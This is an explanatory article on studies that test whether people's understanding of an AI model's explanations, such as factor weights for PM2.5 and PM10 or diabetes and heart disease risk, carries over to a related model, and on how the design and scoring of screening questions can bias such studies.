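# Does understanding an AI model in one domain carry over to another? How transfer studies and their screening questions work

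## Learning about a model in one setting and using that knowledge in another

Transfer studies test whether people who have learned how an AI model makes predictions in one setting can use that knowledge to anticipate a related model's predictions in another. Suppose a nurse has worked for some weeks with a model that estimates patients' risk of diabetes. Beside each estimate, the screen shows how much age, body mass index (BMI), blood sugar and a few other measurements raised or lowered it, and the nurse has learned the pattern. The clinic then brings in a model for heart disease that uses the same measurements, and the nurse has to decide how much of the pattern still holds.

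Some knowledge of how a model predicts diabetes can carry over to how it predicts heart disease. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), trained a neural network on American health survey records to predict both diseases from the same six measurements. They then summarised its behaviour for each disease as a short list of weights. BMI had about the same weight for both diseases, while age counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. High average blood sugar raised the diabetes estimate but slightly lowered the heart disease estimate. This reversal is a property of the summaries and the data behind them, not a medical finding. But a nurse who assumed that high blood sugar raises both estimates would misjudge the model's heart disease estimate.

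Situations like the nurse's are becoming common. More than 80 percent of physicians now use AI in their work, for an average of 2.3 purposes each, according to *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), a summary of survey findings from the American Medical Association. That average includes other uses of AI, so we can't tell from it how many physicians consult two related risk models. But related predictions are increasingly available together. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) presents Delphi-2M, a single model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history, about as accurately as existing single-disease models. Nobody will study a thousand explanations one at a time, so people will rely on what they learned from the first few.

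### Models, explainers and factors

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called inputs, to estimate something unknown, such as a patient's risk or a house's sale price. Developers fit the model to past records that contain the answer. Accurate models are often hard to interpret because an input's effect can depend on its own level and on the other inputs. For example, the price of a house may rise faster as its living area grows.

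An explanation is anything a designer shows people to help them understand such a model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls a system interpretable if its workings can be put in terms that people understand. An explanation can therefore take many forms, such as a highlighted picture, a rule, or a comparison with a similar case. Wang and colleagues use an explainer, a second and much simpler model that imitates the first. They take its design from *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024).

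To build an explainer of this kind, researchers collect the complex model's predictions for many cases and fit a weighted sum to them. Because they fit the sum to the predictions rather than the true answers, a good explainer will reproduce the model's mistakes. Each weight in the sum is called a factor. In the house-price example that Bo and colleagues use, the factor for bathrooms is $17,000, so three bathrooms contribute $51,000 to the estimated price. The contribution varies from house to house but the factor stays the same, so someone who remembers the factors can work out an estimate for a house whose estimate nobody has explained yet.

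Wang and colleagues make one adjustment to the arithmetic. A weighted sum normally includes a constant, the output when every input is zero, and a patient with an age and a BMI of zero means nothing to anyone. They measure each input from its average instead, and the constant becomes the output for an average case:

explainer's output = output for the average case + the sum, over all inputs, of factor × (value − average value)

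### A worked explanation

The tutorial in the air pollution study takes participants through one case, in which a neural network predicts PM2.5, the concentration of airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, from readings of four gases and the wind speed in Beijing. The gas readings are in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Input | This case | Average | Difference | Factor | Partial amount |
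|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 19 | 28 | −9 | 0.3 | −2.8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 118 | 85 | +33 | 1 | 32 |
| Carbon monoxide | 6,800 | 2,668 | +4,132 | 0.04 | 148 |
| Ozone | 2 | 41 | −39 | 0.3 | −12 |
| Wind speed (m/s) | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Average case | | | | | 199 |

Sulphur dioxide is 9 below its average and has a factor of 0.3, so it lowers the estimate by a little under 3. Wind has a negative factor because stronger wind goes with fewer particles. Here the wind is slightly weaker than usual, so it raises the estimate by about 0.1. The explainer's output is the sum of the last column, −2.8 + 32 + 148 − 12 + 0.1 + 199, or about 364.

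Some rows in the table don't multiply out exactly, because the interface displays rounded factors but calculates with exact ones. The largest discrepancy is for carbon monoxide, where 4,132 × 0.04 is 165 but the table shows 148, which matches a factor of about 0.036. A factor is the same in every case, while a partial amount also depends on the reading in that case. Carbon monoxide therefore has the smallest factor in the table but by far the largest partial amount of the five inputs, because its readings are in the thousands.

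The neural network's own prediction for the same case was 377. The explainer's was 13 lower, a difference of a little under 4 percent. Researchers call this kind of closeness faithfulness. A participant's estimate is also faithful to the extent that it matches the output it is meant to reproduce. Wang and colleagues measure an explainer's faithfulness over many cases with R², which is 1 when one set of numbers matches another exactly and 0 when it does no better than giving the average every time. Their PM2.5 explainers scored 0.88 to 0.89 against the network. The diabetes and heart disease explainers scored 0.72 and 0.74, so even a person who had mastered them would often be some way off the network's output.

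Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, which compares a prediction with the world. Against real PM2.5 measurements, the network scored 0.76. A weighted sum fitted directly to those measurements scored only 0.67, so the researchers kept the network and explained it instead of replacing it with the simpler model. A participant's predictions can match the explainer perfectly but not the network, or match the network but not the actual PM2.5 level, so anyone designing a study has to decide which match to score.

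### Forward simulation

Researchers cannot directly observe what someone has understood about a model, as Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, so they infer it from what the person can do. The usual test is forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed in 2017 among several ways of judging an explanation with ordinary people and simplified tasks. The person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. If the model will predict a concentration of 377 on a day when the real concentration is 300, the right answer is 377.

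When participants can see the factors, forward simulation of the explainer mainly involves reading a table and doing arithmetic. Wang and colleagues make the task harder by hiding the factors at first, so that participants must recall them. They also ask participants to estimate both the explainer's output and the network's. Davis and colleagues describe a version that doesn't depend on weighted sums, in which people study past inputs and outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict the outputs for new inputs.

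### Original domain, target domain and what can happen between them

A domain is the setting in which someone uses a model. Changing the kind of cases, the quantity the model predicts or the inputs it shows makes a new domain. A person first learns about the model in the original domain, and researchers then test that understanding in a related target domain. For the nurse, diabetes prediction is the original domain and heart disease prediction is the target domain.

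The Beijing network, for example, also predicts PM10, which measures particles up to 10 micrometres across. For the case in the table, the PM10 explainer gives 395. Its value for the average case is 228, compared with 199 for the PM2.5 explainer. Its factors for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide are about a tenth larger, and its other three factors are nearly the same.

In useful transfer, a participant who has learned the PM2.5 explainer keeps the factors that still hold for PM10, adjusts the rest, and estimates close to 395 with little new to remember. When nothing transfers, the participant treats PM10 as a new subject and either memorises a second list of six numbers or gives up and guesses. Memorising may well lead to the correct answer, but it takes more effort. In overgeneralization, the participant applies the PM2.5 numbers unchanged and gets 364, which is 31 too low.

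An error of that size is easy to overlook because the study's feedback screens count an estimate within 10 percent as correct. Since 364 is within 10 percent of 395, a participant who noticed no difference between the two domains would still appear to understand the PM10 explainer on this case. Carrying factors over between diabetes and heart disease can cause worse errors, because the factor for blood sugar changes sign and a person who reuses it moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

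Wang and colleagues saw this kind of behavior when they asked 16 university students to think aloud while working with the two diseases. Students who had no explanation for the target disease tended to rely on the original one, and one described doing mental arithmetic with the original factors. The sample is too small to show how common this habit is. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) as evidence that explanations from one domain can influence people's decisions in another. In those experiments, laypeople played an investment game and property experts estimated listing prices for German apartments.

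According to Wang and colleagues, the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who published a 1923 study of whether first-year Latin helped pupils read English, concluded that transfer depends on identical elements in the two performances. By that standard, the two particle explainers should be a favourable pair, because three of their factors are nearly identical. But learners can't tell from the original domain alone which elements will be identical in the new one.

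Transfer studies measure what a person learns about a model in one setting and applies in another, whereas "transfer learning" in machine learning refers to methods by which a model reuses what it learned from one dataset or task on another. A single study can involve both kinds of transfer. Wang and colleagues trained one network to predict both diseases, which lets the network use whatever the two tasks have in common, but a person looking at the outputs will not necessarily know what those common elements are.

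### The outline of a transfer study

A typical study begins with a tutorial that introduces the two domains and teaches participants to read the explanation. Screening questions during or just after the tutorial remove people who cannot yet read it, so that a later failure is more likely to come from the change of domain than from misreading the explanation. Participants then practise by estimating outputs, looking at the explanations, and comparing their estimates with the right answers. In the test, they see cases from the target domain without the factors in view, and the researchers compare groups that received different explanations of that domain, or none. Wang and colleagues combine practice and test. Each participant works through 20 cases drawn at random from both domains, estimating first from memory, then with whatever explanation their group receives, and finally seeing the correct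 outputs. The "original" domain in this design is the one that serves as prior knowledge, but its cases do not all come first. Which prediction is the original is chosen at random, so some people go from diabetes to heart disease and others the opposite way. At the end, participants try to recall the factors and say how they differ between the domains. In the version with two diseases and two particle sizes, 400 people passed the screening, and the median participant took 71 minutes.

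## Deciding what counts as understanding that has carried over

Participants in a transfer study read explanations, estimate outputs from memory, list factors and compare the two domains. Someone can do well on some of these tasks and badly on others, so the designer has to decide in advance which answers count as transferred understanding and which show only that a participant learned the original domain.

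### A ladder of abilities

The abilities progress roughly from reading an explanation on the screen to recognizing when it no longer applies. The sample questions below use the two particle explainers and, in the last row, the nurse's two diseases. The first five resemble questions that Wang and colleagues asked, and the sixth is an addition.

| Ability | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
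| Reading an explanation on the screen | With the PM2.5 factors in view: does each extra unit of nitrogen dioxide add about 32 to the estimate? | No, it adds about 1; 32 is the partial amount in this case |
| Recalling factors | What is the PM2.5 factor for ozone? | 0.3 |
| Predicting new cases in the original domain without help | Here are five new readings, including ozone at 232. What will the PM2.5 explainer give? | About 240 |
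| Predicting target cases | What will the PM10 explainer give for the same readings? | 273 |
| Stating how the two domains differ | Is the nitrogen dioxide factor smaller, similar or larger for PM10, and does it have the same sign? | Slightly larger, same sign |
| Recognizing when the old knowledge does not apply | A patient has high blood sugar. Can you reuse the diabetes factor to estimate the heart disease output? | No, the factor changes sign |

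Testing whether people can read, recall and predict within PM2.5 doesn't measure transfer, because a person who does all three perfectly may still treat PM10 as a new subject. These tests are still useful, because someone who never learned the PM2.5 explainer had nothing to carry over, and we could learn little from their failure on PM10. Someone who recalls the explainer can still predict badly, for example by remembering that the ozone factor is 0.3 but forgetting to multiply it by the difference from the average. Wang and colleagues' interface does that multiplication once participants have typed in their factors, so estimates made with it depend more on memory than on arithmetic.

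Predictions of target cases can provide initial evidence of transfer, but only if the cases are well chosen. With the readings in the table, someone who applies the PM2.5 numbers unchanged will answer about 240, which is wrong because it is more than 10 percent below 273. On a test built from cases like the one in the tutorial, where applying those numbers unchanged gives an answer within the margin, someone who overgeneralizes would get full marks.

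Participants can also answer correctly about the target domain without using what they learned in the original one. They may have memorised a second list of factors, or may know something about air pollution. To rule this out, a study needs a comparison group that takes the target test without having learned the original domain. Wang and colleagues taught the original domain to every group, so their comparisons can show which explanation of the target domain works best, but not how much the original learning contributed.

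Questions about how the domains differ test whether a participant has connected them. The answers are weaker evidence when the explanation has already listed the differences, because a participant can repeat them from memory. One version of the interface listed them with labels such as "1.1 X Bigger".

The blood sugar question tests for overgeneralization. The right answer depends on when the researcher asks it. Before the participant has seen anything about heart disease, the best answer is "I can't tell yet". But someone who distrusts all old knowledge would get every such question right, so the test also needs questions about factors that still hold, such as BMI. Participants show most convincingly that their understanding has carried over when they keep the BMI factor, drop the blood sugar factor, and predict heart disease outputs accordingly.

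### Understanding as a set of abilities

The ladder assumes that we can judge understanding by what people can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) defend that assumption in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They give four criteria for a useful account of understanding, without trying to settle what understanding is, which philosophers still dispute. The account should draw on research from the disciplines involved, cover different people's needs, lend itself to testing, and make clear how understanding serves further aims such as fairness. They think an account based on abilities meets all four.

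They group the relevant abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with software that ranks job applicants, one of whom, April, comes tenth.

- Recognizing: the hiring manager knows that the number on the screen is April's rank.
- Assessing: someone can tell when a rank is unreasonable.
- Predicting: a careers consultant can anticipate how the software will rank her.
- Intervening: April changes her application to get a better rank, or a developer changes the software.
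- Explaining: someone can say what produced the rank.
- Designing: someone could specify the parts of such a system and how they work together.

The later abilities tend to be harder, but the order is not strict. A person may be able to explain how the software produced a rank without knowing enough about the job to judge whether the rank was reasonable.

Transfer is not one of the six. The closest ability is drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases, which Speith and colleagues take from the philosopher Alison Hills. The transfer ladder mostly tests recognizing and predicting in two domains instead of one. A designer could add an intervening question, such as which gas reading would have to fall, and by how much, to bring the PM10 estimate below 200. Piltaver and colleagues used this type of task in a 2014 study, cited by Speith and colleagues, that asked people which values in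 a decision tree had to change to alter its classification.

The claim that "participants understood the model" is incomplete unless the researcher says which ability they had and with respect to what. The ability must also be reliable. Someone can parrot an explanation, or guess correctly when a system has only a few possible outputs. To catch this, Speith and colleagues suggest asking people to rephrase the explanation or predict a range of hypothetical cases. They reject self-reports as a measure because people can feel that they understand without having the ability.

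Speith and colleagues consider an objection, taken from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, that abilities are a consequence of understanding and not understanding itself. A person may understand something but lack the words to explain it. They concede that abilities may be fallible proxies on a demanding philosophical view, but argue that abilities are still the most useful thing to measure. In a transfer study, a participant with weak arithmetic may know exactly which factors changed between diabetes and heart disease and still miss every estimate. Asking about the differences as well as the outputs lets that participant show this knowledge.

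### What psychologists have found about transfer

Psychologists have tested transfer of learning for more than a century, and their results give reason to expect less of it than common sense suggests. In Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, six people took a test of one skill, trained in a related one, and took the first test again. In one experiment they practised estimating the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess, and then judged the areas of other shapes. All but one improved more on shapes similar to the practice rectangles than on dissimilar ones.

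In their third article under the same title, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) studied reading. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this practice, they were tested on finding other pairs of letters, misspelled words and single capitals. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. Their times still fell, to 95, 91 and 86 percent of the first attempt, although they missed more words. Without that group, the researchers could have wrongly attributed the effect of repeating a test to transfer.

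One person in the same series spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. Their time on the practice task fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and their errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, their time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, while their errors rose from 15 to 50. Among the five people who practised with *e* and *s*, accuracy improved most clearly with *s* and *p* and with *e* and *r*, pairs that share a letter with the practised pair. Results like these are behind Thorndike's idea of identical elements. Because Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and warned against relying on any single record, the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

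If transfer is this specific, it's better to score the shared and changed factors separately than to use a single score for "understanding the second model." A participant may carry the BMI factor over correctly and the blood sugar factor wrongly, and the average would look like moderate understanding of both.

People may also fail to use knowledge they have. Gick and Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and in a follow-up in 1983. Students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. About 10 percent of students solved the problem without the story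 and about 30 percent after reading it. When the experimenter hinted that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75 percent, which suggests that most of those who could use the analogy had not thought of doing so without the hint.

A transfer study can give such a hint unintentionally. Wang and colleagues' tutorial opens with the statement that participants "will learn about two similar application scenarios". This is a reasonable test of whether people can use old knowledge when prompted, but it doesn't show whether they would think to use it at work. With AI models, though, the more common failure may be reusing knowledge where it doesn't apply. A fortress and a tumour look nothing alike, but two disease models may share a screen layout and every input, which encourages people to assume that what they know about one holds for the other.

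How far a result generalizes depends on how much changed between learning and test. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, sort transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern content: whether people learned a specific procedure or a general principle; whether the test measures speed, accuracy or choice of approach; and whether people must recall and select the relevant knowledge themselves or are told what to use. The other six concern context: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and task format.

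By these standards, the move from PM2.5 to PM10 is very near transfer. The participant sits at the same computer, answers the same type of question in the same format, and finishes within about an hour. The nurse may encounter the second model months later, between patients, and with colleagues offering opinions. Success in the study would therefore be weak evidence that the nurse's understanding would carry over, even if the nurse's two explainers were as similar as those for PM2.5 and PM10. A study designer who can change only one thing might add a delay before the second model, since that requires no new material.

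Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, object to the standard test of transfer, in which people solve a new problem with no chance to look anything up or learn from feedback. They call this sequestered problem solving. They propose testing preparation for future learning instead, meaning how well earlier experience equips people to learn something new. In one of their examples, college students and fifth-graders wrote plans to protect bald eagles, and the plans were about equally poor. The usual test would therefore have shown no benefit from the extra years of school. But when asked what they would need to find out, the fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about the eagles' relationship with their habitat.

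This proposal suits AI explanations because a clinic that installs a second model will probably supply an explanation with it. The practical question is whether a nurse who knows the diabetes explainer learns the heart disease explainer faster than a newcomer would. A study can test both kinds of readiness if it starts with a few target cases without an explanation, then shows everyone the explanation, and finally measures progress on new cases. The cases without an explanation have to come first, because once participants have seen the target explanation, nobody can tell what they would have done without it.

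### The explainer, the model and the world

Any of these tests may score answers against the explainer's output, the model's output or the truth. Studies often refer to "understanding the AI" without specifying which of the three they scored against.

A sample trial from Wang and colleagues' survey shows how much the three can differ. It uses the readings in the table above, for which the PM10 explainer gives 273 and the neural network gives 300. With the factors hidden, the answer entered for the explainer is 290, which is 6 percent too high and counts as correct. The answer entered for the network is 419, which is 40 percent too high and counts as wrong. But if the monitoring station had measured a real concentration of 420 that day, 419 would have been an almost exact estimate of it.

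The participant then sees the explanation and answers a question about the network again. This time the answer is 274, which is 9 percent too low and counts as correct. But the partial amounts on the screen add up to 274, so anyone who can add could have given this answer knowing only that the explainer imitates the network. Asking where the imitation fails would better test whether the participant understands the network. Wang and colleagues did this in their early practice trials, asking whether the explainer's output would be lower or higher than the network's and by roughly how much.

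Confusing the model with the world can cause more serious mistakes. A participant who says that high blood sugar lowers the heart disease estimate is right about the explainer. But if the participant concludes that high blood sugar protects the heart, the explanation has helped cause a medical error. An experienced nurse might make the reverse mistake and answer from medical knowledge that high blood sugar raises the estimate. A study that scored answers only against the explainer would count the nurse, but not the first participant, as having failed to understand.

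Wang and colleagues describe this as a problem of spurious explanations. A model trained on flawed data can learn relations that don't hold in reality, and its explainers inherit them. Because the researchers fit the explainers for both domains together, an error in one can also distort the other. Wang and colleagues expect non-experts to accept these spurious explanations and experts to lose trust in them. So each question should make clear whether participants are to give the explainer's output, the network's prediction, or the patient's risk. Asking experts for all three would show whether a wrong answer comes from misunderstanding the model or from disagreeing with it.

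### Whether predicting outputs is a good test

People usually use a model to help them decide something rather than to guess its output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, ran two online experiments and a think-aloud study about judging the fat content of meals to test whether this difference matters. Participants predicted what the AI would decide in the proxy task, and made the decision themselves with the AI's help in the actual task. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the actual task. An explanation that does best in forward simulation may therefore not lead to the best decisions.

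Forward simulation can still be the right test for the narrower claim that knowledge of one model has carried over to another. It tests that knowledge more directly than a decision task does, because decisions depend on many other things. A participant can score well on a decision task by blindly following a model that is usually right, or by ignoring the model and relying on their own knowledge of the subject. Prediction is also sometimes the real task. Speith and colleagues point out that April may only need to anticipate whether the software will get her an interview to decide what to do.

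This reply doesn't cover the nurse, who has to decide when to rely on the heart disease model and when to overrule it. A study that claims to improve such decisions has to include them, preferably with target cases in which the model is wrong, so that participants who follow it blindly make mistakes. Motivation also matters. Wang and colleagues paid a bonus of three pence for each accurate response, up to £1.80, and they acknowledge that this encouraged effort that people may not make in ordinary use. People who can predict the second model's output when paid to try may not bother on a busy ward.

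### Why self-ratings are not enough

Research on everyday knowledge gives a reason to doubt people's own reports that they understand the second model, although asking them would be the easiest test. People tend to think they know how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil first demonstrated it with familiar devices and natural phenomena.

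Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use AI explanations. The study's model predicted the risk that a borrower would default, using seven facts about each loan request. Participants saw a table of 16 requests in which coloured shading marked how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring the table freely, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. They rated it again after writing 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, after answering eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing their results. Forty people did this with a moderator present and 107 did it alone online.

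*Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, reports that 63 percent of the moderated participants and 72 percent of the online participants lowered their ratings between exploring the explanations and seeing their test results. They had good reason to, since the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

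| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants ended up rating their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. They spent an average of 3.8 minutes on the explanations, compared with 9.8 for the moderated group, and were more confident in their predictions even though they did slightly worse. Nobody took the test without explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether the explanations improved people's predictions. The explanations did raise people's confidence, but much of this confidence disappeared when participants saw their scores.

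The study involved only one domain, but a second domain gives people more opportunity to overrate themselves, because they can mistake familiarity with the layout and inputs for knowledge of the new model. Seeing the results lowered the average self-rating in both groups, but answering the prediction questions did not. This matters for study design because a participant who takes a transfer test and never learns the score may well leave as confident as before.

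## Writing and scoring the screening questions

People often misjudge how well they understand an explanation, so researchers screen them before the trials begin. The wording and scoring of the screening questions determine who takes part, and poor wording or scoring can make a useless explanation look helpful.

### Four kinds of check

Researchers use "screening" loosely for several checks that show different things. The table gives an example of each that could appear in a study of the two particle explainers.

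| Check | Example | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility filter | Are you over 18 and fluent in English? | The person claims to belong to the group under study |
| Attention check | Choose "wind speed" below to show that you are reading. | The person read that line |
| Comprehension question | With the PM2.5 factors in view, how much does one more unit of ozone add to the estimate? | The person can read that part of the explanation |
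| Manipulation check | Did the explanation for PM10 tell you how its factors differ from those for PM2.5? | The person noticed what the researchers varied between groups |

Researchers can also ask background questions without using the answers to exclude anyone. Before the tutorial on the explainer, Bo and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about house prices and AI, and told them there were no right or wrong answers. Researchers can later use such answers to see whether an explanation helps novices more than experts.

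A wrong answer to a comprehension question can come from carelessness or difficulty with the material, so it helps to include an attention check. Someone who passes the attention check but fails the comprehension question probably needs better teaching, while someone who fails both may be skimming.

Passing the screening also doesn't guarantee that understanding will transfer, because someone who can read the PM2.5 explanation may still not know what changes for PM10. Everyone in Wang and colleagues' main experiments had passed, but their estimates for the target domain still varied with the explanation they received.

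### What the printed questions catch

Wang and colleagues print their third screening question, Q3, in full. It appears under the earlier PM2.5 case, in which the explainer gives 364 and the neural network 377. Participants had to pick the true statements from a list of five, paraphrased here.

| Statement | Right answer | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit of nitrogen dioxide adds about 32 to the estimate | False, it adds about 1 | Confusing a partial amount with a factor |
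| The partial amount for carbon monoxide is 148 | True | Reading the wrong column |
| The explainer's prediction is 3.6% | False, it is 364 | Confusing the gap between the two predictions with a prediction |
| The network's prediction is 377 | True | Mixing up the explainer and the network |
| The explainer's prediction is lower than the network's | True | Reading the gap the wrong way round |

The two false statements are well made because each gives the wrong meaning to a number on the screen. A participant who only looks for "32" will find it and mark the statement true. The nitrogen dioxide statement matters most for what comes later, because someone who believes it will expect 10 more units of the gas to raise the estimate by 320, when the explainer raises it by about 10.

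The true statements are easier. Participants can find 148 and 377 by searching the screen, and the interface displays "3.6% Lower" under the explainer's prediction, so they don't have to compare the two numbers. None of the five statements requires participants to apply a factor to a new reading or notice that a factor is negative.

Two more statements would fill these gaps. The first, "A stronger wind raises the PM2.5 estimate," is false because wind has a negative factor, but participants who judge the direction from wind's partial amount of +0.1 will mark it true. The second, "If ozone rose from 2 to 12 and nothing else changed, the explainer's output would rise by about 3," is true, and participants have to multiply to check it.

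### A question that may teach the answer

The fourth question, Q4, raises a different problem. Wang and colleagues print it on the tutorial page for the transfer explanation, the version of the interface that shows how each PM2.5 factor changes for PM10. This version gives a "scale" for each factor, the number by which to multiply the PM2.5 factor to get the PM10 one. Participants had to judge three statements:

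- The PM10 factor for sulphur dioxide is 1.1. (False. The scale is 1.1, and the factor is about 0.33.)
- Carbon monoxide has a scale of 1, so its factors for PM2.5 and PM10 are about the same. (True.)
- All the scales are positive, so each input has the same direction of effect on both predictions. (True.)

The sulphur dioxide statement is an ordinary comprehension question, since it catches people who confuse a scale with a factor. The other two closely resemble the final test, in which participants compared the size and sign of each factor across the two domains. Anyone who remembered the last statement could answer the question about signs for every input.

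The same thing happened in Wang and colleagues' second experiment, in which both explainers predicted PM2.5 but one used air pressure as an input and the other used temperature. One screening statement was that pressure and temperature are negatively correlated. Another described the link between wind speed in the two sets of inputs as "strongly positive". Participants later rated these same links from strongly negative to strongly positive.

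A question like Q4 can teach people the relationship the study is supposed to measure. It can also change who is in the group, because people who cannot follow the relationship fail and leave. Wang and colleagues say the tutorial varied with the explanation, but they don't say in their account of the procedure whether the other groups had to answer an equivalent question. If they didn't, both effects would favour the transfer explanation.

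It is reasonable to teach more when an explanation is more complicated, since a clinic would train its nurses to use it, but the result then reflects the explanation and its lesson together. To separate them, a designer could teach scales with an unrelated example, such as a house-price model in which the factor for bathrooms doubles from one city to another. Participants would learn what a scale is without learning anything about PM10.

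### Guessing, pass marks and second attempts

Each of the five statements in Q3 is either true or false, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to answer. If participants have to get all five right, someone who answers at random has a 1 in 32 chance of passing, or about 3 percent. If four out of five is enough, six of the 32 patterns pass and the chance rises to about 19 percent. Q4 has only three statements, so a guesser has a 1 in 8 chance of getting them all right.

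Few people guess completely at random, though. Someone who can find numbers on the screen will recognise the three true statements in Q3, and if they toss a coin for each of the other two, they will pass one time in four. Q3 tests understanding mainly through those two statements, so it protects against guessing much less than it would if the chance of passing were really 1 in 32. Repeating the same two traps with a new case would lower the chance to 1 in 16.

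Retries also make it easier to pass by guessing. Someone who answers Q3 at random five times has about a 15 percent chance of passing at least once. If the survey shows which statements were wrong, anyone can pass on the second try. A designer who allows retries should use a new case with new numbers each time.

Bo and colleagues used a longer test, with mostly multiple-choice questions. They compared four ways of explaining house prices: one list of factors for all houses, separate lists for smaller and larger houses, a general list with adjustments for larger houses, and a different list for each house. Each type of explanation had its own screening page. On the page for separate lists, participants had to pick a value, a factor and a partial price from five options each. They also had to decide which list applied to each of four houses, and give the outputs of the explainer and the AI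 to within 10 percent. Someone guessing at random would get all seven multiple-choice answers right about once in 10,000 tries.

Some of these questions are worth copying. For one of the four houses, participants learned only the building's quality grade. The choice of list depends on living area, so the right answer was "Not enough information". This catches people who know that there are two lists but not how to choose between them. The wrong options for the bathroom factor include $120,000, which is the factor for grade, and $720,000, which is the partial price for grade. The researchers can see from a wrong answer what the participant confused.

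Neither team reports the pass mark, the pass rate for each explanation, or whether participants could try again. Bo and colleagues told participants that they had to answer correctly to continue, which suggests that a single mistake meant failure. Wang and colleagues' printed questions are all about air pollution, so readers can't check whether the health version was harder.

It is also unclear how much help participants had. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say they ran both their small and large studies face to face so that staff could give minor clarifications. This is hard to reconcile with recruiting the large samples through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants for online studies. Whether staff helped matters because a well-timed clarification can let someone pass who would otherwise have failed.

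### Who is left after the screening

Bo and colleagues also recruited through Prolific. Of the people they screened, 160 passed and 336 failed, a pass rate of 32 percent. Wang and colleagues report only how many people passed, which was 400 in the experiment with two diseases and two particle sizes and 222 in the one that changed the inputs. If their pass rate was also 32 percent, about 1,240 people would have started the first experiment, but the real number could be very different.

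The results apply to people like those who pass the screening questions. Wang and colleagues accept that their interface leaves out people who are less comfortable with mathematics, and they expect it to benefit users who are numerate and motivated. In the small think-aloud study that went with their second experiment, two students, one of them studying nursing, did not understand the transfer explanation, which used a grid of numbers to relate the two sets of inputs.

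A clinic can't exclude the two-thirds of its nurses who fail the screening questions. If an explanation raises scores by 15 points among the 32 percent who pass and does nothing for the rest, the average gain for the whole staff would be about 5 points. The average effect could even be negative if the others misread the explanation and act on it.

On the other hand, nurses might do better than these pass rates suggest. Someone taking a paid survey has little reason to study a tutorial closely, and some of the 336 people who failed may have been rushing. A nurse who will use the model for years has more reason to learn it, and can ask a colleague for help. Data on which questions people failed and how long they spent on the tutorial would be useful, because many quick failures would suggest haste more than inability.

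### How screening can create a false effect

Both teams assigned participants to an explanation and then screened them with questions that depended at least partly on that explanation. This can bias the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, patience and everything else, so any large difference in their scores should come from the explanations. But if the screening removes different kinds of people from each group, the groups are no longer similar.

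Suppose that half of all people would score 80 on the final test and half would score 50, whichever explanation they see, so the new explanation has no effect. The new explanation has a hard screen that only the stronger half can pass. All of the stronger half and half of the weaker half can pass the easy screen for the old explanation.

| | Old explanation, easy screen | New explanation, hard screen |
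|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Average score if everyone took the test | 65 | 65 |
| Stronger people who pass | 50 | 50 |
| Weaker people who pass | 25 | 0 |
| Average score of those who pass | 70 | 80 |

The new explanation appears to raise scores by 10 points, although it has not helped anyone. A larger sample would make the researchers more confident in this false result without removing the error.

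Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, work out the general form of this bias. For a simple case in which skill affects scores, it comes to:

difference among those who pass = effect of the explanation + effect of skill on scores × (average skill of those who pass in the new group − average skill of those who pass in the old group)

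If we measure skill by the score a person would get anyway, the invented example gives 0 + 1 × (80 − 70) = 10. In practice, researchers cannot calculate the second part because they have not measured every trait that matters. Montgomery and colleagues show that the second part can be any size, in either direction.

The bias can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a clearer explanation adds 5 points to everyone's score and is so easy to read that everyone passes its screen. Its group will average 70. If only the stronger half passes the screen for the old explanation, that group will average 80, and the better explanation will look 10 points worse.

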